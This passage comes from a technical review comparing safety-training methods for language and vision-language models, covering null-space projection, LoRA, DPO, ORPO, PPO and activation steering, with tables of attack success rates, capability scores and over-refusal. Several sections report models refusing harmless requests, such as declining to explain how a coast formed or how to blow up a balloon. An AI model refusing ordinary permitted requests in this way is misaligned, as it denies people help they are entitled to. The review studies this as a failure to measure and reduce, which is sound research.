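They tested this by running GRPO with the penalty, without it, and with projection in its place (NSPO). Without the penalty, the models became safe but lost a lot of general ability. With it, they kept their ability but gained much less safety. NSPO did well on both. The loss without the penalty suggests that fresh replies alone may not preserve ability, even though Chen and colleagues removed the same penalty with little effect in most of their runs. Their models were learning to solve puzzles and follow instructions, and a model rewarded only for safe replies may lose more of its general ability.

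For the main comparison, Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 safety prompts and used a moderation model to score the replies. They computed the null space from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. The table shows the average of seven attack success rates (ASRs) and the average of seven ability scores, both in percent. Weighted DOOR is Zhao and colleagues' method, and BFPO is a preference method that also trains on helpfulness data.

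| | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Ability | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| Weighted DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO had the lowest average ASR on both models. It lowered Llama's average ability score by 0.6 points and didn't lower Qwen's. The largest single drop was on AlpacaEval, where Llama's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Most of the safety gain came from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because the original models already did well on the other safety tests. The other methods in the table learn from stored pairs of replies, while NSPO learns from newly generated ones, so the GRPO runs are better evidence for the effect of the projection itself. As with OGPSA, the tests don't measure over-refusal, which a model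 trained only on safety prompts could easily develop.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

LoRA limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but training still chooses the directions. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that this limit is enough to make a model safe without damaging its reasoning. They measured the stable rank of the changes that full fine-tuning makes, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the change. In a 14-billion-parameter model, it was between 40 and 100 for most layers. Earlier work had found that one or a few directions can control refusal, so they suspected that most of those changes were unnecessary and that some of them damaged reasoning.

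They trained DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues' dataset of stock refusals. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten. In the main runs, LoRA had a rank of 4 and changed only the feed-forward layers. They tested the models on AIME, GPQA and stricter versions of the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe and sharply reduced their scores. With LoRA, the results varied by size and test:

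- The 7B model matched or slightly exceeded its original scores on AIME and both coding tests, and fell slightly short on GPQA. Its safety score was about 3 points lower than with full fine-tuning.
- The 8B model kept most of its ability but lost some accuracy on AIME.
- The 14B model was about as safe as with full fine-tuning. It had a small but persistent loss of reasoning ability, mainly on AIME and the two coding tests.

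Varying the rank on the 14B model gave some support to the explanation. Reasoning scores were similar at ranks 1, 4 and 8, lower at 64, and lowest with full fine-tuning. But safety was also lower at rank 64 than at rank 4. Updating only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked almost as well as updating all of them, while updating only early or late layers gave a clearly worse trade-off.

Part of the gap on the coding tests comes from the fully fine-tuned model refusing to write code. The standard testing program starts each reply with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it pushed the model to write code that it would otherwise often have refused to write. They suspect that the sentence explains why another study found high coding accuracy after full fine-tuning. If they are right, the fully fine-tuned model could still program, and interference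 with its programming skill cannot explain the whole drop.

LoRA did much worse in Sun and colleagues' experiments. After SFT and DPO with LoRA, Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8 and its GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. Guessing would score far above 10.3%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or failing to give its answer in the expected form.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory that could account for the difference. In a simplified linear model, full fine-tuning overwrites the old skill completely. The damage from LoRA is at most about

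C · (r − r_new) / d_old

where C is the loss from forgetting the old skill entirely, r is the LoRA rank, r_new is the rank that the new task needs, and d_old measures how many directions the old skill spreads over. If the rank is 3 higher than necessary, the limit is 19% of C for an old skill with d_old = 15.5, but only 2.5% for one with d_old = 118.5. LoRA should therefore protect a complicated skill better than a simple one. They expected reasoning to be complicated and instruction following to be simpler. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. That agrees with the theory, but the model was also much smaller, and nobody has measured d_old for either skill.

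Learning rates may be a simpler explanation for the conflicting results. Developers usually use a higher rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for LoRA, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both methods, 50 times the rate Sun and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. LoRA may have looked bad in Sun and colleagues' study, and full fine-tuning in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, because the rate was too high.

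### What the reference data protect

Projection should protect only the skills that the reference data represent. Sun and colleagues checked this by changing the reference data for SFT on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reference data | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety training | 44.8 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| None (plain SFT) | 90.5 | 0.79 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
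| Helpful conversations | 91.6 | 1.16 | 73.4 | 58.0 |
| Truthful answers | 86.1 | 3.70 | 73.1 | 62.9 |
| Both | 87.4 | 3.61 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 91.2 | 3.44 | 73.1 | 60.6 |

The choice of data clearly matters, but the abilities it protects don't match its subject. Mathematics problems restored factual recall, and truthful answers protected instruction following better than helpful conversations did. The mathematics and truthfulness sets both consist of questions with definite answers. Projection may therefore have protected the general habit of answering such questions, which refusal training weakens, rather than knowledge of any subject. The refusal rate on SimpleQA would help to test this explanation, but the published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

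For NSPO, Niu and colleagues found that a sample drawn from a mixture of subjects preserved ability better than one drawn from any single subject. When they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, ability rose and safety fell, because a larger sample leaves fewer free directions. A stricter threshold for calling a direction free had the same effect. Projection therefore still involves a trade-off, because ordinary text also uses some of the directions that would make a model safer. The developer has to choose how many of those directions to give up.

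### Larger steps

The first-order condition holds only for small steps. If we add curvature to the two-weight example, so that the reference loss is −w₁ + ½w₂² and both weights start at zero, the initial gradient is still (−1, 0). One projected step of (0, −0.4) raises the loss by only 0.08, but ten steps in the same direction raise it by 8, a hundred times as much. The gradient is then (−1, −4), so a program that still projects away only (1, 0) misses most of the gradient.

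Sun and colleagues found that refreshing the directions matters. When they computed the directions only once, Qwen scored 1.02% on SimpleQA and 58.0% on IFEval after SFT, hardly better than with no projection. But more frequent updates were not always better. In DPO, updating every two steps instead of every five made the model safer but lowered IFEval from 63.4% to 59.9%.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse the reverse problem, in which training on a harmless task damages safety. They assume that the training gradient starts almost orthogonal to the directions that safety depends on, and that the curvature of the loss then bends the training path towards them. Under those conditions, the drift into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and so with t⁴.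 Doubling a short training run would then multiply the damage by about 16.

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection solves the problem only as it stands at one moment, unless the developer keeps updating the projection. This is too strong for a method that projects every step, because that blocks drift into the original sensitive directions. The criticism applies to the extent that the sensitive directions themselves change direction, as they seem to have done in the run without refreshing. The researchers tested whether the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions predicts harm, and found that it mostly did in full fine-tuning but not with LoRA. They did not test the fourth-power law or measure the curvature it depends on, which would take too much computing.

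### Size and direction

In the toy experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. An explanation based on the direction of the weight change predicts this result. For example, the updates (4, 0) and (0, 4) are the same size, but if an old skill depends only on the first weight, only (4, 0) harms it. NSPO is a similar case in real models. It moved the weights further than either version of GRPO did, but it moved activations on general prompts less than GRPO without the KL penalty did. Niu and colleagues judged both kinds of movement from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, so the comparison is rough.

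If direction is what matters, the poor result for one rejected measure, the Fisher-weighted distance, is harder to explain than the others. This measure counts a change more heavily if the old task is sensitive to it. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.01 for the two weights, the squared distances for (4, 0) and (0, 4) would be 16 and 0.16, so the measure takes some account of direction. Yet it explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, the same as a measure that ignores the old task entirely.

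Fisher information's likely weakness is that it describes the network only near its original weights. Springer and colleagues use it to approximate damage, with an error that grows as the cube of the distance from those weights. The toy networks trained until they had fully learned the new task, which may have taken them too far for the approximation to hold. So the result rules out explanations based on the amount of weight change and casts doubt on explanations in which the important directions are fixed at the start. It does not refute an account in which the directions change during training, and the same toy network offers some support for one, since the steps that changed its outputs most also pointed most strongly in the harmful direction.

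Other researchers have looked for the important directions in the original weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared weight updates with "principal" weights, the largest ones in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, while SFT concentrated on them, which might explain why SFT causes more forgetting. But reinforcement learning also tended to change small weights. A coarse number format registers small updates more easily in those weights, so rounding may explain part of the pattern. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a repair that restores the original weights' effect within the principal directions after SFT and keeps the new effect elsewhere.

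Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea on refusal training. LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with the main directions of the original weights than full fine-tuning's did. When they removed the overlap with the top 64 directions and scaled up the rest of the update, the 14B model did somewhat better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other. Penalizing overlap during training made little difference. LoRA had reduced capability only slightly, so there was little to recover, but these results give no reason to think that overlap with the largest directions is the main cause of the capability loss.

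A more basic objection is that safety may have no directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the main directions in which safety training had changed five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. For both kinds of update, keeping only the part that lay in those directions preserved more of the effect than keeping an equally large random part. When they trained on a mixture of both and removed those directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. Any training seems to have a large effect in these directions.

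This makes it unlikely that a developer can isolate safety in one part of the network and ordinary skills in another. OGPSA and NSPO need only an update that improves safety while avoiding the directions that matter most for a sample of ordinary text. A network with billions of weights can have many such updates, even if safety and skill use mostly the same parts of the network. The most direct test of the explanation would be to measure how much of the safety gradient lies along the protected directions, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work.

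## Direct comparisons on text models

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it against other methods. Four studies from 2026 instead compare several established methods by training the same models with each. Their results differ on which method makes a model safest and which reduces capability the most.

- Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three kinds of steering on released assistants of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters.
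- Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and with ORPO.
- Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.
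- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, took assistants whose safety training they had deliberately undone and compared six ways of restoring it.

The next table combines their results, in percent. The first three studies each used at least two sets of harmful requests, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets from each. The sets from Guan and colleagues are a role-play jailbreak and an instruction not to refuse. Those from Nguyen and colleagues are WildJailbreak (a set of disguised requests) and StrongREJECT. Those from Janiak and colleagues are plain requests from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

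In the first two studies, ability is the score on MMLU. Janiak and colleagues ran no such test, so their figure is the share of ordinary instructions for which a judge model rated the reply at least as accurate and complete as a reference reply. The last column names any method that left the same model about equally safe, so the methods' ability scores can be compared directly.

| Study and model | Method | ASR, two tests | Over-refusal | Ability | About as safe as |
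|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, average of three models | Untreated | 41.1 / 28.8 | 20.5 | 65.9 | |
| | DPO | 2.7 / 1.7 | 27.7 | 65.3 | – |
| | Flow steering | 30.8 / 19.8 | 28.1 | 61.6 | – |
| | Contrastive activation addition | 40.7 / 29.1 | 21.7 | 66.3 | Untreated |
| | Probe steering | 40.9 / 28.9 | 20.3 | 65.7 | Untreated |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | 55.5 / 65.5 | 6.0 | – | |
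| | SFT | 47.8 / 34.3 | 59.6 | 35.5 | – |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 6.7 | 42.8 | 31.5 | – |
| | ORPO | 21.8 / 1.2 | 34.4 | 28.5 | – |
| Same study, Gemma-2-9B | Base model | 59.1 / 72.1 | 0.4 | – | |
| | SFT | 44.2 / 31.0 | 36.0 | 52.5–55.0 | – |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 / 7.9 | 0.8 | 41.0–43.0 | – |
| | ORPO | 3.4 / 0.0 | 31.6 | 45.0–48.0 | – |
| Same study, Qwen3-8B | Base model | 51.2 / 33.3 | 17.2 | – | |
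| | SFT | 35.3 / 7.4 | 62.4 | 55.5–59.0 | SFT with reasoning |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 / 4.3 | 24.0 | 64.5 | SFT |
| | ORPO | 18.8 / 3.8 | 32.0 | 49.5–57.0 | – |
| Janiak and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | SFT without safety data | 57.9 / 91.4 | 1.2 | 62.0 | |
| | PPO | 18.0 / 0.4 | 0.9 | 58.9 or 65.7 | DPO, roughly |
| | DPO | 12.6 / 2.6 | 2.2 | 63.4 | PPO, roughly |
| | KTO | 31.2 / 37.1 | 0.8 | 65.8 | – |
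| | ORPO | 39.0 / 50.1 | 1.2 | 64.2 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | Largest fall in most cases | – | Largest loss | – |
| Same study, Gemma-2-9B | All six methods | Small or partial fall, some rises | – | Little change | – |

Only two pairs of methods in the table made the model safer and reached about the same level of safety: SFT with and without reasoning on Qwen3-8B, and DPO and PPO on LLaMA-7B.

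### DPO against steering

Guan and colleagues gave every method the same 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. DPO trained LoRA adapters on them. Contrastive activation addition used the difference between the average activations of safe and unsafe replies as its fixed vector, and probe steering took its fixed vector from a linear classifier that tells the two apart. Flow steering trained a small network to move activations from unsafe to safe, and applied it in three steps while the model ran.

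The averages hide large differences between the models:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MMLU | HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | HumanEval | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.6 | 66 | 65.2 | 82 | 75.0 | 76 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 66 | 62.4 | 78 | 75.2 | 70 |
| Flow steering | 43.2 | 62 | 65.6 | 82 | 76.0 | 94 |

Flow steering lowered MMLU only on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and DPO lowered it only on Llama. So Qwen2.5-1.5B is the only model on which DPO beats flow steering on both safety and MMLU. On Llama, flow steering left MMLU intact but let through 15.3% of the role-play requests, while DPO let through none. Nobody knows whether flow steering could bring Llama's ASR to zero, or how much capability Llama would lose if it did.

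The HumanEval scores are all multiples of 2%, so each model was apparently tested on 50 problems. DPO's average loss of 3.4 points is then five problems out of 150. Flow steering raised the 14B model's score from 76% to 94%, a difference of nine problems, but the model may not have become better at programming. Ordinary instruction training also raised the untreated model's score to 92%, so it could probably already solve most of those problems and was losing points because of the form of its answers.

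A later sweep over layers and strengths suggests that the two fixed vectors would have protected little even if Guan and colleagues had added them more strongly. The best setting for contrastive activation addition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, at four times the main strength, lowered the ASR only from 60.6% to 51.4%. On Llama, the same strength at an earlier layer raised the ASR from 38.8% to 61.8%, while over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%, so the model refused both harmful and harmless requests less often. Safe replies in the training pairs may differ from unsafe ones in many ways besides refusing, so a vector built from the difference need not point towards refusal. The sweep did not include capability tests, so it doesn't give a trade-off curve.

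The order of the methods also depends on how much data they get. For Qwen2.5-1.5B under the instruction not to refuse, where the untreated model had an ASR of 34.9%, the rates were:

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow steering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

A developer with 200 good pairs would get more safety from flow steering than from DPO, though flow steering also seriously lowered this model's MMLU score. DPO overtakes it on safety at around 1,000 pairs. More data does not make up for pairs that lack a clear contrast. DPO on all 63,094 pairs in the unfiltered dataset, not all of which pair a safe reply with an unsafe one, left the ASR at 9.9%. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO needs a clear difference between the two replies.

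Guan and colleagues then trained the DPO models on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Their average HumanEval score rose from 71.3% to 80.0%, matching the untreated models after the same training, so the coding ability lost to DPO was evidently easy to recover. But the ASR under the role-play jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, which means the training also removed much of the safety.

### ORPO, reasoning and unequal data

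ORPO has the lowest ASR on all three models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but their description of the training data doesn't support their claim that they held it fixed and varied only the objective. The SFT runs used 16,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs, so they matched the BeaverTails prompts with the original BeaverTails collection and ended up with 11,179 prompts. That is too few to include the 16,000 ordinary requests, and they mention no Alpaca data for ORPO. ORPO apparently saw almost three times as many safety examples as SFT and no ordinary ones, which could explain much of its advantage in safety.

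XSTest's safe prompts are harmless but look dangerous. ORPO refused fewer of them than SFT did on every model, although the difference on Gemma is small. ORPO trained without ordinary requests, which one would expect to make a model refuse too much. Ordinary requests evidently did little to protect the SFT models from this problem. They made up four out of five SFT training examples, and Llama still refused 59.6% of the safe prompts. Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in a mix with twenty ordinary examples for every refusal.

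The missing data may matter more for MMLU. These were base models, and the SFT versions learned to follow instructions from Alpaca. If the ORPO versions were trained only on safety dialogues, their lower scores could reflect less practice in answering questions rather than damage from refusal training. The study reports MMLU scores only alongside its steering results and only for the trained models, so readers can't calculate any capability lost from the starting point.

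The MMLU sample is also too small for most of these comparisons. It has 200 questions from five subjects. At an accuracy of 35%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.35 · 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.066

or about 6.6 points either way. For the difference between two such scores it is roughly 9 points, if one treats them as independent. The 7 points between SFT and ORPO on Llama are therefore well within chance, and ORPO's 28.5% is not clearly better than guessing among four options.

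Repeated measurements differ by similar amounts. The ranges in the combined table come from runs with zero steering strength. Adding nothing to the activations should leave the model unchanged, but the ORPO version of Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% in one such run and 57.0% in another.

Training with reasoning appears to have lowered Gemma's score by about ten points relative to SFT, a difference about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Answer format may explain part of the drop. In one printed example, the Llama model trained with reasoning was told to reply with a single letter but wrote a paragraph and chose the wrong option.

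On Qwen3-8B, SFT with and without reasoning gave nearly equal safety, with ASRs whose margins of error overlap on both tests. The reasoning version refused 24.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 62.4% for the other version, and scored at least 5.5 points higher on MMLU. However, Nguyen and colleagues turned on Qwen's built-in thinking mode only for the reasoning version, and thinking before answering could raise the MMLU score regardless of the safety training. Thinking also makes every reply longer, a drawback that these tests don't measure.

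On Gemma, choosing between reasoning and ORPO involves a trade-off. The reasoning version refused almost none of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak requests. The ORPO version gave harmful answers to 3.4% of those requests but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues also added a refusal direction to the models they had trained. They compared two groups of layers. In the "recognition" layers, activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ most relative to their size. In the "execution" layers, swapping the activations of one kind of prompt for those of the other has the largest effect on whether the model refuses. The next table shows the results as the strength of the added direction rose from 0 to 20, with ASR measured on 250 WildJailbreak requests.

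| Model and layers steered | ASR, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 after SFT, recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3 after SFT, execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3 after ORPO, recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| Qwen3 after ORPO, execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |
| Gemma-2 after SFT, recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma-2 after SFT, execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
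| Gemma-2 after SFT with reasoning, recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma-2 after SFT with reasoning, execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |

On Qwen3 after ORPO, steering either group of layers brought the attack success rate to about 8%. Steering the recognition layers lowered MMLU by 15.5 points, compared with half a point for the execution layers. At equal safety, the choice of layers can therefore matter more than most of the differences between methods in the combined table.

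For Qwen3 after SFT, steering the recognition layers worked slightly better than steering the execution layers once intermediate strengths are considered. Steering the recognition layers at strength 10 gave an ASR of 15.6% and an MMLU score of 59.5%, both slightly better than the results of steering the execution layers at strength 20. The damage from steering the recognition layers came between strengths 10 and 20, so the results at the top strength alone seem to favor the execution layers, as in the previous comparison.

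Steering at strength 5 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU scores to between 11.5% and 24.5%, depending on the training method, and steering at strength 10 reduced them to between 0% and 4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had stopped producing usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and knowledge overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. However, they don't scale the added vector to the size of each model's activations, so the same strength can be a larger relative change in one model than in another. They also don't report ASR for the steered Llama models, so readers can't tell how much safety improved as accuracy fell.

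Steering in the opposite direction can undo some over-refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma's ORPO version away from refusing, its refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the ASR rose from 3.2% to 4.0% and MMLU stayed at 45.0%. About a third of the over-refusal therefore contributed almost nothing to safety. Steering worked less well on Qwen3 after SFT, where over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0% but the ASR rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

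### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO

ORPO was the safest method in the study by Nguyen and colleagues but the least safe of the four that Janiak and colleagues tested. The results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with forms of SFT. Janiak and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B checkpoint with no safety training and applied each method to a mixture of ordinary and safety preferences. ORPO made the checkpoint safer, but DPO and PPO made it much safer still.

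Janiak and colleagues also used the reward model from PPO training to pick the best of 16 replies from the checkpoint, without training the checkpoint further. The two ASRs were 54.0% and 88.1% with this method, compared with 18.0% and 0.4% with PPO. Picking the best reply is limited to what the checkpoint writes, and it rarely wrote a safe reply. PPO could make the rare refusals more common with each round.

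None of the four methods clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary instructions. On a set of harder, multi-step instructions, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 82.7% and KTO raised it to 83.9%. This is weak evidence that the safety training did not reduce capability. The training mix contained about 9,700 ordinary instructions along with about 10,800 safety examples, and training on the ordinary instructions could hide damage from the safety examples. The study also did not test mathematics, coding or academic knowledge.

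DPO and KTO made the model wordier. On AlpacaEval prompts, the judge found 53.4% of the SFT model's replies at least as concise as the reference, but only 31.7% of DPO's and 37.8% of KTO's. ORPO's share barely changed, at 53.0%. The judge is not very reliable on conciseness, as human raters agreed with it on 63.2% of those comparisons, compared with 98.4% of the safety ones.

DPO and PPO are close enough in safety for a rough comparison of capability, since DPO was safer on BeaverTails and PPO was safer on DataAdvisor. But the paper reports two accuracy figures for PPO on AlpacaEval at the same setting, 58.9% in one table and 65.7% in another. DPO scored 63.4%, so whether PPO did better or worse depends on the table. PPO's conciseness scores differ even more.

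False-refusal rates differ little between the methods, because the prompts were ordinary instructions that don't look dangerous. Even so, Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL divergence from the checkpoint below 6 because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point. This limit held down over-refusal, and perhaps also how safe the model became.

The ranking of DPO and KTO also changes between models. DPO was much safer than KTO on LLaMA-7B, but on Qwen2, KTO had ASRs of 16.9% and 15.8%, while DPO had 42.4% and 42.1%. Janiak and colleagues list a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. That could explain why KTO was less safe on LLaMA-7B, but not why it was safer on Qwen2.

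### Restoring lost safety

DPO seems to reduce capability the most in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who used 950 preference examples to make altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B safe again. Besides DPO and ORPO, they tried SFT with LoRA and with three other techniques that train only a small number of added weights. They measured safety on 1,900 harmful questions and capability as the average of MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

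On Llama, DPO usually restored the most safety, except when Zhang and colleagues had undone the original safety training with LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA. DPO also caused the largest loss of ability. The size of that loss is hard to judge because they call it notable in one place and slight in another, and publish most of the scores as coloured maps. Since DPO changed both safety and ability the most, the result does not show that it reduces ability more than the other methods for the same gain in safety.

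One of the few exact figures is for SFT with LoRA on 500 examples from a different dataset, which lowered one Llama model's average ability from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model following instructions less well, which lowers its scores because the tests require answers in a set form. The learning rate may have contributed, since they used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the SFT methods, almost seven times the 3 × 10⁻⁵ they used for DPO and ORPO.

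Gemma's ability stayed about the same under all six methods, but in most cases Gemma had kept its safety through the first stage, so there was little to restore. LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO even made some of these still-safe models less safe. This is probably because the preferred reply in a preference dataset only has to be safer than the rejected one, and may be worse than what a safe model would have written. SFT and ORPO train the model to imitate that reply, while DPO uses only the comparison between the two replies, which favours safety even when neither is good.

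### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement over ORPO and SFT arises because some datasets suit one method better than another. ORPO did well when it was trained on many safety examples and compared only with SFT, but less well when it was compared with DPO and PPO on a shared data mixture. SFT does badly when the preferred replies are only somewhat safer than the rejected ones. Flow steering performs best when good preference pairs are scarce, but DPO overtakes it when they are plentiful.

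The disagreement over how much capability DPO removes is harder to explain. The loss was small on average in the study by Guan and colleagues but the largest in the study by Zhang and colleagues, although both trained rank-16 adapters and included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One study started from the released model, and the other from versions that had already been through harmful training. The tests also differed. None of the four studies ran IFEval, on which DPO lowered Llama's score so much in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A drop in instruction following would barely show on multiple-choice questions but could greatly lower scores on tests with strict answer formats.

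In all three studies that applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama lost more capability than another model on at least one test. In Guan and colleagues' study, it was the only one of three models to lose accuracy on MMLU, but the drop was 2.8 points on what appear to be 500 questions, where each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it lost ability where Gemma did not. In Sun and colleagues' study, its average ability fell by 9 points, compared with less than 2 for Qwen2.5-7B. None of these results is conclusive alone, but together they suggest that the choice of model can affect capability loss as much as the choice of method. A ranking of methods from experiments on Llama may therefore be a poor guide for someone training Qwen or Gemma.

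The four studies also don't test circuit breakers or a KL penalty on harmless prompts, two of the most promising methods. In other experiments, circuit breakers lowered scores on standard tests only slightly.

Trade-off curves would be more informative than further single results, and they need not require many more training runs. A model partway through DPO or SFT is less safe than the final model and usually less altered. Testing checkpoints from several stages of each run would show roughly how much ability the model has lost under each method by the time it reaches a given ASR. Nguyen and colleagues came close to this by testing five steering strengths, which let them show that the better choice of layers depends on the strength.

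## Results for models that see images or hear speech

Developers usually make a vision-language model by adding image input to a finished text assistant. This removes much of the assistant's refusal training, so developers have to repeat that training with images. In published comparisons, the second round has lowered average capability scores by 0 to 61 points. Most of the extreme losses occur because models refuse to answer or stop answering in a readable form, not because they have lost ability.

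### How adding vision weakens refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured the damage to safety in Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. They used a common recipe in which an image encoder turns each picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The first stage of training changes only the projector. The second stage also changes the language model, through SFT on questions about pictures and helpful answers to them.

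The data contained little that was harmful, because every example flagged by a safety classifier or an image filter had been deleted, but the attack success rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, while the average of seven ordinary language tests stayed at 51.4%. The model had become more likely to answer any request, plausibly because it was trained on many examples that never call for a refusal.

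The attack success rate was 96.2% on harmful requests that included a picture, so what remained of the refusal training hardly worked for images. Earlier research had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusal, and freezing them during the conversion lowered the attack success rate by 17 percentage points on text but only 6 on images.

### SFT, DPO and the order of training

Lee and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals. Two attempts used VLGuard, a dataset of about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples with pictures, where most replies to the unsafe examples are short refusals. Sequential SFT trained the model on VLGuard after the conversion. Mixed SFT added VLGuard to the conversion data, so the model learned to process images and to refuse at the same time.

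For DPO they converted a different model, Tulu 2, because Llama 2 Chat had already been through preference training, which would have made the effect of DPO harder to isolate. They ran DPO once with text-only safety pairs and once with SPA-VL, which has about 93,000 pairs with pictures. All figures in the next table are percentages. Questions in MMBench and SEED-Bench have four options, and those in MME have two.

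| | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest refusals | MME | Mean of MMBench and SEED-Bench | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with vision | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| Mixed SFT | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| Sequential SFT | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 2.0 | 62.2 | 42.1 |
| Tulu 2 with vision | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| DPO, text pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
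| DPO, image pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 50.2 | 65.9 | 60.6 |

The capability means are calculated from the individual test scores, because several of the averages that Lee and colleagues print do not match those scores. For sequential SFT, they print a fall from 64.3 to 42.3, which is close to the calculated fall. For DPO with text pairs, they print 63.4 but the scores give 64.9, so a loss of 0.3 points looks like 1.9. The overall attack success rates they print for DPO with image pairs also do not match the individual rates. Weighted by the number of prompts, as the other rows appear to be, the overall rates would be about 23% on text and 13% on images.

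MME accounts for almost 90% of the collapse after sequential SFT. The model's MME score fell 59 points to 2%, while its scores on the other two tests fell by an average of 4 points. MME questions have two options, so a model that could not interpret images at all would still score about 50% by guessing. Lost ability can therefore explain at most about 11 of the 59 points. The model must have lost the rest by refusing or giving no readable answer.

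The printed replies suggest that the problem is the model refusing harmless requests. When shown a picture of a rocky coast and asked how the coast might have formed, the model replied only that it could not assist. It also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, claiming that the image showed a potentially dangerous object, although the prompt included no image.

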